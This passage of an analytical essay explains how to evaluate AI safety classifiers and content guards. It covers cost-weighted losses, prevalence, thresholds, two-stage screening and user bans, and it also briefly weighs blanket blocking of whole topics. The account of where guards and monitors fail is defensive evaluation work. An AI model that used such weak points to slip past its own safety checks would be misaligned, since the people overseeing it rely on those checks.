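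The map also depends on which models it includes. Hu tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini for reference but left it off the map. It flags 5.7% of harmless items and misses 24.9% of harmful ones. If included, it would have the lowest expected loss in six of the 15 cells. At 1% prevalence with λ = 10, for example, its expected loss is 0.081 per message, compared with 0.100 for flagging nothing.

Medical researchers' decision curves already include the trivial rules. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, for example, a risk model has a higher net benefit than either rule at thresholds from 5% to about 38%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.6.

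### Chance and wording

Small gaps between classifiers can reverse by chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines leaderboards on which one language model judges the answers of ten others. It repeatedly resamples the test prompts, using the same sample for both models in a pair, and checks whether their order holds. Four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs on each leaderboard were too close to separate, mainly because of which prompts happened to be in the test. These counts apply only to those leaderboards, but anyone with two classifiers' verdicts on the same items can run the same check.

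Nemotron leads Qwen Guard by 0.004 on F1. With 79,331 texts, that is only about twice the typical chance variation if the two guards' errors are unrelated. Its three-point lead on accuracy is much less likely to be due to chance. In Safety-Flag, Gemma scores 0.511 in the bottom right cell of the map and flagging everything scores 0.500. That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance with about 700 harmful items.

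The wording of the judge's instructions can also change rankings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models for safety using 12 versions of those instructions. The safest and least safe models stayed the same, but some in the middle changed places.

Hu found a larger effect from swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On the items from WildGuard's benchmark, Gemma's false-alarm rate fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 31% and its miss rate fell from 33% to 9%. The two models nearly exchanged error rates, so swapping the letters alone could completely change a cost map for these items.

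### Different thresholds

Qwen Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. Harsh and colleagues count "controversial" as unsafe, which gives it a recall of 84.0% and first place. Counting it as safe lowers recall to 46.8% and puts Qwen Guard tenth. This works like raising a threshold, because the model's labels stay the same but the system flags fewer texts.

The tenth-place version may be the more useful one. Its precision is 89.1% and its calculated false-alarm rate is 6.9%, both better than any other guard's in the comparison. It dominates ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard. At 1% prevalence, it would have the lowest cost for ratios from about 15 to 79, and ShieldGemma, DynaGuard and Granite Guardian would drop out of the cost table.

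The developers' own results depend on the same choice. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for a strict setting, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose setting, which counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, the 4B model scores 69.5 with the strict setting, lower than four of the seven other models compared, and 82.8 with the loose setting, higher than all seven.

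For its headline averages, the Qwen Team used whichever setting, strict or loose, scored better on each benchmark. This gives the 4B Qwen3Guard model an average of 89.3 on English prompts, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard. With one setting for every benchmark, the average would be 85.6 (strict) or 86.2 (loose), and PolyGuard would be ahead. The other two sizes of Qwen3Guard also fall behind PolyGuard with a single setting. Picking the setting after seeing the test scores gives Qwen3Guard an advantage its rivals didn't have, although an operator can reasonably pick the setting that suits its own policy.

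Testing a guard at the usual threshold of 0.5 can understate its performance. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested guards on Southeast Asian languages and found that the F1 of both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1.

Some guards leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are almost exactly zero or one. With a 1% limit on false alarms, it keeps only about a tenth of its recall. To compare guards fairly, an evaluator could use separate data to set each guard's threshold for the same weighting of misses against false alarms, then keep that threshold fixed for the test.

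### Different test data

Changing the reference labels can reverse a ranking even when the classifiers' verdicts stay the same. Harsh and colleagues labelled texts from RealToxicityPrompts as unsafe if their toxicity score was above a cut-off, and tried five cut-offs. Qwen Guard had the highest recall at all five. It also had the highest F1 at 0.3 and 0.4, but Nemotron had the highest at 0.5, DynaGuard at 0.6 and Granite Guardian at 0.7. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of unsafe texts from 90.6% to 24.4%, and false alarms lower F1 more when fewer texts are unsafe.

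Error rates also vary between tests. WildGuard has a false-alarm rate of 33% and a miss rate of 26% in Harsh and colleagues' comparison. In Safety-Flag, its rates are 13% and 11%, averaged over six benchmarks, one of which overlaps with its training data. So a break-even ratio from one test may not hold on another, even at the same prevalence.

The difference is larger for GPT-OSS Safeguard. On the prompts in *TRACE*, it has an F1 of 0.87 and ranks sixth of 18 guards, while in Harsh and colleagues' comparison it has an F1 of 0.38 and ranks 13th of 14. ShieldGemma 2B scores lower than it in the first test, at 0.49, but higher in the second, at 0.59. One likely cause of this reversal is the texts, and another is the instructions, since GPT-OSS Safeguard judges each text against whatever policy the tester writes for it. Prevalence can't explain the reversal, because 57% of the TRACE prompts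 and 54.7% of Harsh and colleagues' texts are unsafe.

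## What the system does with the label, and which metric that calls for

Per-label scores, exact match and flag-or-pass scores give different weights to a wrong label. How much a wrong label matters depends on what the system does with the classifier's output, so it can't be determined from any test set.

For any system, the deployment loss has the same form:

deployment loss = average over all items of cost(action, true content)

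The labels affect the loss only through the action the system takes, so two sets of labels that lead to the same action have the same loss. A metric that scores one set higher than the other is measuring something other than the loss. The right metric for a system ranks classifiers in the same order as their average loss.

### Blocking on any label

If any one label is enough to block a message, the system can only block the message or let it through, so the matching metric is the expected loss from that decision.

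Scores for single labels can badly mislead a developer here. Suppose a guard has ten labels, each label wrongly fires on 0.5% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one label fires on a harmless message is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 = 4.9%

Each of the ten labels has an excellent false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but the product blocks about one harmless message in 20. Keeping the total at 0.5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per label. The total could be as low as 0.5% if the same few messages set off all ten labels, or as high as 5% if no message sets off more than one. The per-label rates are the same in both cases, so the developer has to measure false alarms with every label switched on.

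A guard is also more likely to catch a message that contains several kinds of harm. If it detects each of two kinds 80% of the time, independently, the message gets through only 4% of the time. A guard can even catch harmful content under the wrong label. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) allows for this by taking the highest score in any category from each of two classifiers that lack a category for hate speech in images.

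An eleventh label with the same error rate would block about 475 more harmless messages in every 100,000. If it also caught five harmful messages that the other ten labels missed, it would be worth adding only if a miss were more than 95 times as bad as a false alarm. You couldn't tell this from the new label's own F1, because the guard might already block most of the harmful messages that the label catches.

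### A different response for each label

Many systems do more than block content. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT shows local crisis resources to users at risk of self-harm, while signs that a user plans to hurt others can lead to human review, a ban or a report to the police. A classifier that confuses these two labels can therefore trigger the wrong response.

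The loss then needs a price for each kind of confusion:

loss = sum over i and j of C(i, j) × share of items that need response i and get response j

Here are some invented prices for a chatbot with three responses:

| What the message needs | Gets a normal answer | Gets a refusal | Gets a crisis message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer (harmless) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal (weapons) | 100 | 0 | 2 |
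| Crisis message (self-harm) | 100 | 50 | 0 |

If the system sends a crisis message to someone who wants to build a gun, the mistake does little harm because the person still doesn't get the instructions. Sending a refusal to someone at risk of suicide is a worse mistake because that person doesn't get help.

Suppose guards M and N each judge 900 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, of which 50 are about weapons and 50 are about self-harm. Both flag every harmful message and no harmless one, but M labels 20 of the self-harm messages "weapons", and N labels 30 of the weapons messages "self-harm".

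| | Guard M | Guard N |
|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match | **98.0%** | 97.0% |
| Per-label error | **2.0%** | 3.0% |
| Macro F1 | **0.79** | 0.67 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | **60** |

A flag-or-pass score doesn't distinguish guard M from guard N. M scores higher than N on all three label metrics, although the penalty for M's errors is about 17 times the penalty for N's.

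Exact match equals this loss only if every wrong response costs the same amount k, as noted earlier, and every set of labels leads to a different response, so that no labelling error is free. In that case,

loss = k × (1 − exact match)

A system that files user reports into queues might come close to meeting these conditions if a clerk takes two minutes to move any misfiled report. Exact match can also rank two classifiers correctly when the conditions aren't met, if both make the same mix of mistakes.

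The second condition often fails by design. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises developers to define which policy takes precedence when a text violates several. If self-harm takes precedence over weapons, a guard that detects the self-harm but misses the weapons still triggers the right response, but exact match counts it as wrong. In the guide's sample spam policy, two of the three grades of spam lead to the same output, "INVALID", so confusing those two has no effect either.

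Evaluators can avoid this problem by converting both the predicted and the reference labels into responses before they count errors. This also reduces the number of error weights they need to set. Fourteen labels have 16,384 possible combinations, but a system with four responses can make only 12 kinds of mistake, so 12 weights are enough if messages needing the same response are about equally serious.

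When each label only alerts its own specialist team, the loss is the weighted per-label error mentioned earlier:

loss = sum over labels j of (mⱼ × share of items that miss label j + aⱼ × share that wrongly get label j)

Here mⱼ is the penalty for failing to alert team j, and aⱼ is the penalty for alerting it needlessly. Plain per-label error is the special case in which all these penalties are equal.

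### Action against a person

Bans and police reports apply to a user, so errors add up over everything the user writes. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and a single flag leads to a ban. A user who sends 1,000 harmless messages then has a 63% chance of being banned. Requiring three flags lowers this to 8% if the errors are independent, but they usually aren't. A crime novelist might have 1% of their harmless messages flagged, and would then almost certainly collect three flags in 1,000 messages.

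Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes a similar rule at OpenAI. ChatGPT can end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and the company may pause the account if this happens several times. A false-alarm rate per message wouldn't show how many innocent users such a rule affects. The matching loss counts users:

loss per user = share of innocent users × chance of wrongful action × cost of wrongful action + share of dangerous users × chance of no action × cost of no action

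To estimate it, an evaluator needs whole account histories, with separate results for groups such as novelists and nurses.

A wrongful ban also does far more damage than a wrongly blocked message, so a ban should require a higher probability of harm. Suppose that preventing a harmful act is worth 1,000 wrongly blocked messages. Blocking then makes sense when the probability of harm is above 0.1%. If a wrongful ban is as bad as 200 wrongly blocked messages, preventing the act is worth only 5 wrongful bans, and the threshold for a ban is 16.7%. The same classifier may therefore need different thresholds for blocking messages and banning users.

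凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times article, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband and has almost a million followers. In March 2026, Meta marked their Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception, and a week later it rejected her appeal. Meta told the newspaper that its new AI tools make 13% fewer errors than human staff and find 10% more violations, and that its older tools were responsible for all five bans the newspaper asked about.

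Those two percentages don't establish that wrongful bans have become rarer. Suppose human staff caught 2,300 violations, missed 900 and wrongly banned 100 accounts. A system that caught 2,530, missed 670 and wrongly banned 200 would match both of Meta's figures but wrongly ban twice as many accounts.

The timing of an error also matters. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action in October. Meta blamed security systems that had reacted to a software tool reading profiles and posts, so a test of text labels wouldn't have caught this error.

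Failing to act can be much worse. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the company banned it. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't alert the police because it judged that the activity fell below its threshold for a report. The user killed eight people the following February. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. Because the system flagged the account, a test of the classifier would have counted it as a success. Only a loss defined by the final action counts it as a miss. OpenAI later said that it had changed its policy and would have reported the messages to the police under the new rules, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

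If a service sent every flagged account to the police, most of the users it reported could be innocent. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 0.01% of everyone else. It flags about 10,000 innocent users, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are planning an attack. At OpenAI, trained staff first review flagged accounts in context, including patterns of behaviour over time, and only the most serious cases go to the police.

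A pattern across a user's messages can be much clearer than any single message. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a USA Today article, describes a Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI. An officer who read two months of his messages saw signs of rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The man later pleaded guilty to three charges, including making written death threats.

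OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Outsiders can't estimate either part of the loss without knowing how many referrals were justified and how many dangerous users OpenAI didn't refer.

### Human review with limited staff

If a team can review only K items a day, the loss is

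loss = total harm − harm that the team prevents by reviewing K items

The total preventable harm doesn't depend on the classifier, so the matching metric is the share of that harm in the top K items. This is the case with a fixed number of flags that Flores and colleagues describe, except that here some items do more harm than others.

A classifier that is too inaccurate to act alone can still be very useful to such a team. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and no threshold on any classifier gave both high precision and high recall. But the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones.

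Automatically removing that 3.2% of tweets would be a serious mistake, since only about 4.5% of them would be hateful. The F1 at this threshold would be about 0.08. However, a reviewer reading the same tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 when reading at random.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated teams of reviewers, ranking tweets by a combination of hate score and early engagement because a hateful tweet does more harm when more people see it. A tweet with a 10% chance of being hateful that 1,000 people will see has 100 expected hateful views, while one with a 40% chance and ten viewers has four. Recall would give the two tweets equal weight if both turned out to be hateful.

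With the staffing Twitter had reported, the simulated teams prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate on average. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure in German, but a similar result in Arabic required at least ten times as many. A score at one value of K is therefore a poor guide to how a team of a different size, or one that works in another language, would perform.

Labelling speed also affects exposure. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) finds that the social network Bluesky took a median of 7.1 seconds to apply the label "porn" but 8.4 days to apply "rude", which depends more on human judgement. Recall counts a correct label the same however late it is applied, although most readers may have seen a rude post long before its label appeared.

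Some companies can buy as many reviews as they want. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, study this case by training a small model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong. The system sends the verdicts most likely to be wrong to human reviewers. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an uncorrected error, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost through errors. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile only when

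chance that the verdict is wrong > cost of a review / cost of an error = 0.64

In one test on text, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave 150 wrong verdicts. The counts of errors below follow from the published F1 scores, and the last column adds up the errors left and the reviews at 0.64 each:

| Rule | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors left | Published cost | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | 150 | $127 | 150 |
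| Review when the top two answers are close | 331 | 117 | 33 | $132 | 245 |
| Bachar and colleagues' model | 148 | 105 | 45 | **$38** | **140** |

The model is the best option either way, but it saves only about 7% compared with trusting every verdict, not the 70% that the published costs suggest. The published formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving the error out of those that remain and by also subtracting its cost from the total.

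The simpler rule does so badly because, by the direct count, only 35% of the verdicts it sends for review are wrong, well below the 64% needed to justify the expense. Of the verdicts the model sends for review, 71% are wrong.

F1 can favour the wrong rule here. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite moderated videos, the simpler rule had a higher macro F1 than the model (64.8% against 57.6%) but also a higher published cost ($51 against $40). The simpler rule sent 90 videos for review, compared with the model's 20. A direct count would widen the cost gap, because the simpler rule caught more errors and so gained more from the double credit.

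### Two stages

Careful classifiers are often too slow or expensive to run on everything. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. To limit this, it uses the fast first-stage classifiers described earlier to select what the Safety Reasoner examines.

Suppose the first stage has recall r₁ and false-alarm rate f₁, and the second has recall r₂ and false-alarm rate f₂ on the messages it receives. If k is the cost of one second-stage check and the first stage costs almost nothing to run, then

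pass-on rate q = πr₁ + (1 − π)f₁

loss per message = qk + πλ(1 − r₁r₂) + (1 − π)f₁f₂

Now compare two first stages with the same pass-on rate. The cost of the checks, qk, is the same for both. If one has higher recall by an amount d, it passes on πd more harmful messages per message of traffic and πd fewer harmless ones. As long as r₂ and f₂ don't change, its loss is lower by

πd(λr₂ + f₂)

This is positive at every cost ratio, so the first stage with the higher recall at a given pass-on rate is better. Suppose two first stages each pass on 20,000 of a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. One passes on 95 of the harmful messages and the other 70. Both have a precision below 0.5%, which would be far too low for blocking. But if the second stage catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives and λ is 1,000, using the first stage with higher recall saves the equivalent of about 22,500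 false alarms.

The formula also gives the best threshold for the first stage. Passing a message on makes sense when its probability of being harmful is above

(k + f₂) / (λr₂ + f₂)

If a check is a hundredth as bad as a false alarm and the second stage wrongly flags 2% of what it receives, this threshold is about 0.003%. That is about a thirtieth of the 0.1% threshold for blocking a message directly.

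Default thresholds can therefore make a good first stage look bad. On AI-generated images of self-harm, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reports a precision of 93.3% and a recall of 14.9% for OpenAI's classifier at a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma have recalls of 64.9% and 58.5%, with a precision of about 9% to 18%. At these settings, OpenAI's classifier is the better choice for automatic blocking but would be a poor first stage, because no second stage can recover the 85% of harmful images that the first stage misses. But its AUC of 0.95 means it ranks images well, so a lower threshold might make it a good first stage too. A fair test would set the thresholds so that all three classifiers pass on the same share of images.

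The developer has to run both stages together and calculate their joint cost, including the cost of the checks, because separate scores don't show how much the stages' errors overlap. Suppose that, tested alone on all harmless messages, the first stage flags 5% and the second flags 2%. If their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 0.1%. If the stages tend to misclassify the same messages, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%.

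The weight given to errors should also account for timing. OpenAI sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI can still ban a user after a late verdict, but the user may have already read the instructions.

| What the system does | Loss to count | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on any label | Misses and false alarms in the final verdict | Expected cost, with every label switched on |
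| Takes a separate action for each label | Missed and needless actions, added up over labels | Per-label error weighted by cost |
| Chooses one of several responses | Each kind of wrong response | Confusion matrix with a price for each cell; exact match only if every labelling error costs the same |
| Bans or reports a user | Wrongful actions and failures to act, per user | Expected cost per user over whole account histories |
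| Sends items to a team with K places | Preventable harm outside the K reviewed items | Share of preventable harm in the top K |
| Pays for each human review | Uncorrected errors and the cost of reviews | Expected cost, including reviews |
| Uses a fast first stage and a slower second | Final errors and the cost of second-stage checks | Recall at a fixed pass-on rate for the first stage; joint expected cost for the pair |

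## Whether costs and the prevalence of harm can be known

Most of the losses in the table above depend on how common harm is and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Critics of cost-weighted metrics object that nobody knows either number. Few companies publish the prevalence of harm in their traffic, and the cost ratio may be little more than a guess.

For choosing between guards, the two unknowns act as one. Dividing the expected cost by 1 − π leaves

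false-alarm rate + w × miss rate, where w = πλ / (1 − π)

An operator needs a rough value for w, the cost of running no guard divided by the cost of blocking everything. When harm is rare, overestimating prevalence tenfold has almost the same effect as overestimating the cost ratio tenfold.

### Published estimates of prevalence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation in ChatGPT's traffic:

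| Sign of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns differ by a factor of three to seven, so an operator has to use the share of messages for a rule that blocks messages and the share of users for a rule that contacts users. The definitions in the first row also differ, since the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

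OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as each kind of conversation, had clinicians review them, and then measured real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis that may "change materially", because small differences in measurement matter a lot when cases are this rare. Suppose a detection system with recall r and false-alarm rate f flags a share q of messages. The true prevalence is then

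π = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the system flags 0.05% of messages and has 90% recall, the prevalence is 0.033% with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, but only 0.011% with a rate of 0.04%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rates of its detection system, so readers can't make this correction.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) makes a correction of this kind for a classifier that sorts security incidents by type. The classifier's precision ranged from 93% for one type to 13% for another. Types with low precision got large corrections and wide uncertainty ranges, because the correction is itself uncertain.

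A newer estimate comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic's summary, the conversations came from one week in December 2025, and roughly 1 in 1,300 (0.077%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

The newsletter theslowai reports that the classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. Because severe cases are so rare, that agreement is weak evidence that their measured rate is accurate. If the classifiers wrongly flagged just 0.04% of ordinary conversations, about half of the cases flagged as severe would be errors.

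Prevalence also changes over time. The Decoder reports that the share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and that Anthropic doesn't know why. One possible explanation is a change in who uses the chatbot. The prevalence of deliberate misuse is probably even less stable, since attackers may leave when a guard works and return when someone finds a way around it.

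None of these figures covers requests for malware or weapons. Companies publish some counts of abuse, but these don't measure its prevalence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. A rise in that number could come from more abuse, more users or better detection.

An operator with access to the traffic can read a random sample instead. To estimate a prevalence of 0.01% to within half its value, with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to find about 15 harmful messages, which means reading about 150,000. That is expensive but possible for a large company. A much smaller sample could rule out a prevalence of 1%, which may be enough to show which of two guards has the lower cost.

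### What low prevalence does to precision

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a guard from its two error rates and the prevalence:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here are the results for a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, run on a million messages:

| Prevalence | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
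| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The middle row uses OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. More than 20 of every 21 flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable if a flag only adds a helpline number to the answer, but not if it alerts the police.

Recent tests of related tools also show precision falling sharply when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879, which most readers would call good. At the threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is 7.6% when 2% of cases are attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% are.

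Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. With prevalence fixed at 2%, the same detector's precision is 11.7% if all the harmless cases are ordinary and 3.9% if they are all chosen to be difficult. So an operator needs to know how many harmless messages look like attacks, as well as how many messages are attacks. OpenAI (2025), in a report on malicious uses of its models, estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. Suppose a guard catches 90% of the scammers' requests and wrongly flags 20% of the requests to check a scam. If there are three requests to check a scam for every request from a scammer, the guard's precision on these two groups would be 60%.

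The rule is simpler in odds:

odds that a flagged message is harmful = π/(1 − π) × r/f

*HALLMARK* (2026) applies this to tools that look for made-up references in research papers. If 2% of references are fake, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which catches fewer fakes but raises far fewer false alarms. *HALLMARK* treats the ranking of the tools as independent of prevalence. This holds for a ranking by precision, because a change in prevalence multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by the same number for every tool, but not for a ranking by expected cost, because a higher prevalence favours the tool that catches more fakes.

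### How many test items it takes

Error rates are easier to measure than costs, but measuring a low error rate takes a large test. If a guard's false-alarm rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n harmless messages is (1 − f)^n. At f = 0.1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A tester who sees no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless messages can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

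A good guard would often fail a test that allows no false alarms in 3,000 messages. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% would pass only 22% of the time. Testing on 10,500 messages and allowing up to five false alarms gives the same confidence and raises the guard's chance of passing to 57%.

Recall needs fewer items. To measure a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs

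n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 140 harmful items

Testing a classifier separately on 14 kinds of harm takes about 1,900 harmful messages, or about 140 of each kind. These are hard to find because, at a prevalence of 0.01%, a random sample would need 1.4 million messages to include 140 harmful ones. Testers therefore write harmful messages, generate them or collect ones that an existing classifier flagged, and these may not resemble real attacks.

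Errors in the reference labels are a further problem for false-alarm rates. If a share g of the supposedly harmless items is really harmful, then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − g)f + gr

Suppose a classifier's actual false positive rate is 0.05%, its recall is 90%, and one in 200 test items labeled harmless is harmful. The measured false positive rate would be about 0.5%, ten times too high, because nine in ten of the apparent false alarms would be correct catches. If one in 200 items labeled harmful were harmless, measured recall would change by less than half a percentage point.

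Testers can fix much of this with little work by having experts reread only the flagged items, about 50 in a set of 10,000. But when OpenAI's clinicians judged whether answers to sensitive mental-health messages were acceptable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree that often about which messages are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% depends heavily on which experts do the judging.

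### Where a cost ratio can come from

One approach is to ask the people responsible to choose between concrete outcomes. Suppose that in a million messages, 100 of them harmful, one classifier catches 90 and blocks 1,000 harmless ones, while another catches 95 and blocks 3,000. Someone who prefers the second classifier treats a miss as at least 400 times as bad as a false alarm. Adjusting the 3,000 until the person has no preference shows how many false alarms they consider as bad as one miss.

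The weakness of asking hypothetical questions is that answers can depend on the wording and experts differ. Doctors' ratios for tamoxifen ranged from 32 to 59, even though they had evidence on how often the drug helps and harms. Members of a safety team deciding about an attack that has never happened would probably disagree far more.

Another approach is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its cost in dollars. If 1 in 1,000 missed requests for malware leads to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and the average attack does $1 million of damage, a miss costs $1,000 on average. If a false alarm wastes $1 of a user's time, λ is 1,000. Readers can challenge each assumption, but errors in the assumptions also multiply. If the chance of an attack, the damage and the cost of a false alarm could each be wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, λ could be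 wrong by a factor of about 50 in either direction. The chance of an attack is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on whether the user could have found the same help elsewhere.

Thresholds already in use can also give the ratio, as with the limits on false alarms discussed earlier, but only if the scores are calibrated. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds to reach a target false-alarm rate on harmless examples. One kind of monitor produces raw scores with no fixed range and another produces whole numbers from 0 to 100, so neither threshold is a probability. The weights that Google DeepMind chose for Gemini's classifiers don't show how serious a miss is either, unless the prevalence is known.

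Even a correctly recovered ratio only describes a past choice. If a company set its threshold to limit complaints, copying the implied ratio would tune the next classifier for the same goal.

### Who pays, and the worst cases

Different people bear the costs of the two errors. These invented figures are for a chatbot that screens requests for malware:

| | Cost to the user | Cost to the company | Cost to others |
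|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless request | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Missing a harmful request | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

For the company, letting a harmful request through costs 40 times as much as blocking a harmless one, so it would block a request when the probability of harm is above 2.4%. When everyone's costs are included, the ratio is 680 and the threshold is 0.15%. A company could therefore work out its own costs carefully and still let through far too many harmful requests. Fines and lawsuits can narrow this gap by making the company pay for some of the damage to others.

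Self-harm is different because the user suffers most of the harm when a classifier misses it. On a social network, readers also lose something when a post is wrongly removed, and a company that counts only lost revenue might ignore that.

For catastrophic misuse, the ratio is enormous and very uncertain. Suppose an operator thinks λ for a biological weapons request is equally likely to be 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million. Expected cost rises in proportion to λ, so the operator should use the mean, about 3.4 million. The highest value accounts for 99% of that mean, although it probably has the least evidence behind it. Lowering it to 1 million would cut the mean to about 370,000.

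An operator can sometimes make a decision despite this uncertainty. Suppose that 0.01% of biology questions are harmful and that the operator could use guard G, which has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Blocking every biology question is better than using G whenever λ is above about 95,000. Both means are well above that, so blocking is better whichever mean is right. Anthropic similarly blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5.

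Taken literally, though, the argument could justify blocking almost any topic where someone can imagine a large enough disaster. An operator should therefore ask for some evidence that a missed request could plausibly lead to the disaster, and look for less drastic responses than refusal, such as an answer from a weaker model.

### Publishing rates and break-even ratios

Sceptics conclude that evaluators should publish recall and the false-alarm rate separately, without combining them into one score. A weighted score mixes these measurements with an opinion about harm that other operators may not share. An evaluator that also sells harm classifiers could try several weights and publish the score that favours its own product.

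Defenders of weighting reply that choosing a guard or setting a ceiling on false alarms already implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, choosing G over guard H (70% recall, 1% false alarms) means treating a miss as more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving that ratio unstated doesn't avoid the tradeoff, and it makes a bad choice harder to notice.

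Both sides seem right, because they are talking about different people. An evaluator can publish rates without knowing how bad anyone considers each kind of error, but an operator can't choose between G and H without some view on this. The operator's choice implies only a range, since someone who picks G may think a miss is 30 or 900 times as bad as a false alarm.

Publishing the rates on their own has a drawback, which is that a 1% false-alarm rate looks small until the reader works out the precision. A middle course is to publish both rates, the number of test items and the cost ratios at which the best choice changes:

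| Prevalence | Flag nothing | Guard H | Guard G | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | λ below 1.4 | 1.4 to 20 | 20 to 940 | above 940 |
| 0.1% | below 14 | 14 to 200 | 200 to 9,500 | above 9,500 |
| 0.01% | below 143 | 143 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 95,000 | above 95,000 |

In terms of w, the boundaries are 0.014, 0.2 and 9.5 in all three rows. Readers can calculate w from their own prevalence and costs. Someone who is unsure of both may still find that every plausible value of w falls in the same column. Each guard's range of w spans a factor of 14 or more, so a rough estimate will often do.

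The boundaries should come with error margins. If the tester measured each guard's recall on 140 harmful items and the two guards' errors are unrelated, the true difference in recall could be between 11 and 29 points, rather than the measured 20. At 1% prevalence, the boundary between H and G could then be between about 14 and 36, even if the false-alarm rates are exact. An operator whose ratio is 100 can still tell which guard has the lower total cost, but an operator whose ratio is 25 can't, because 25 falls within that range.

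### Error rates in the EU's transparency reports

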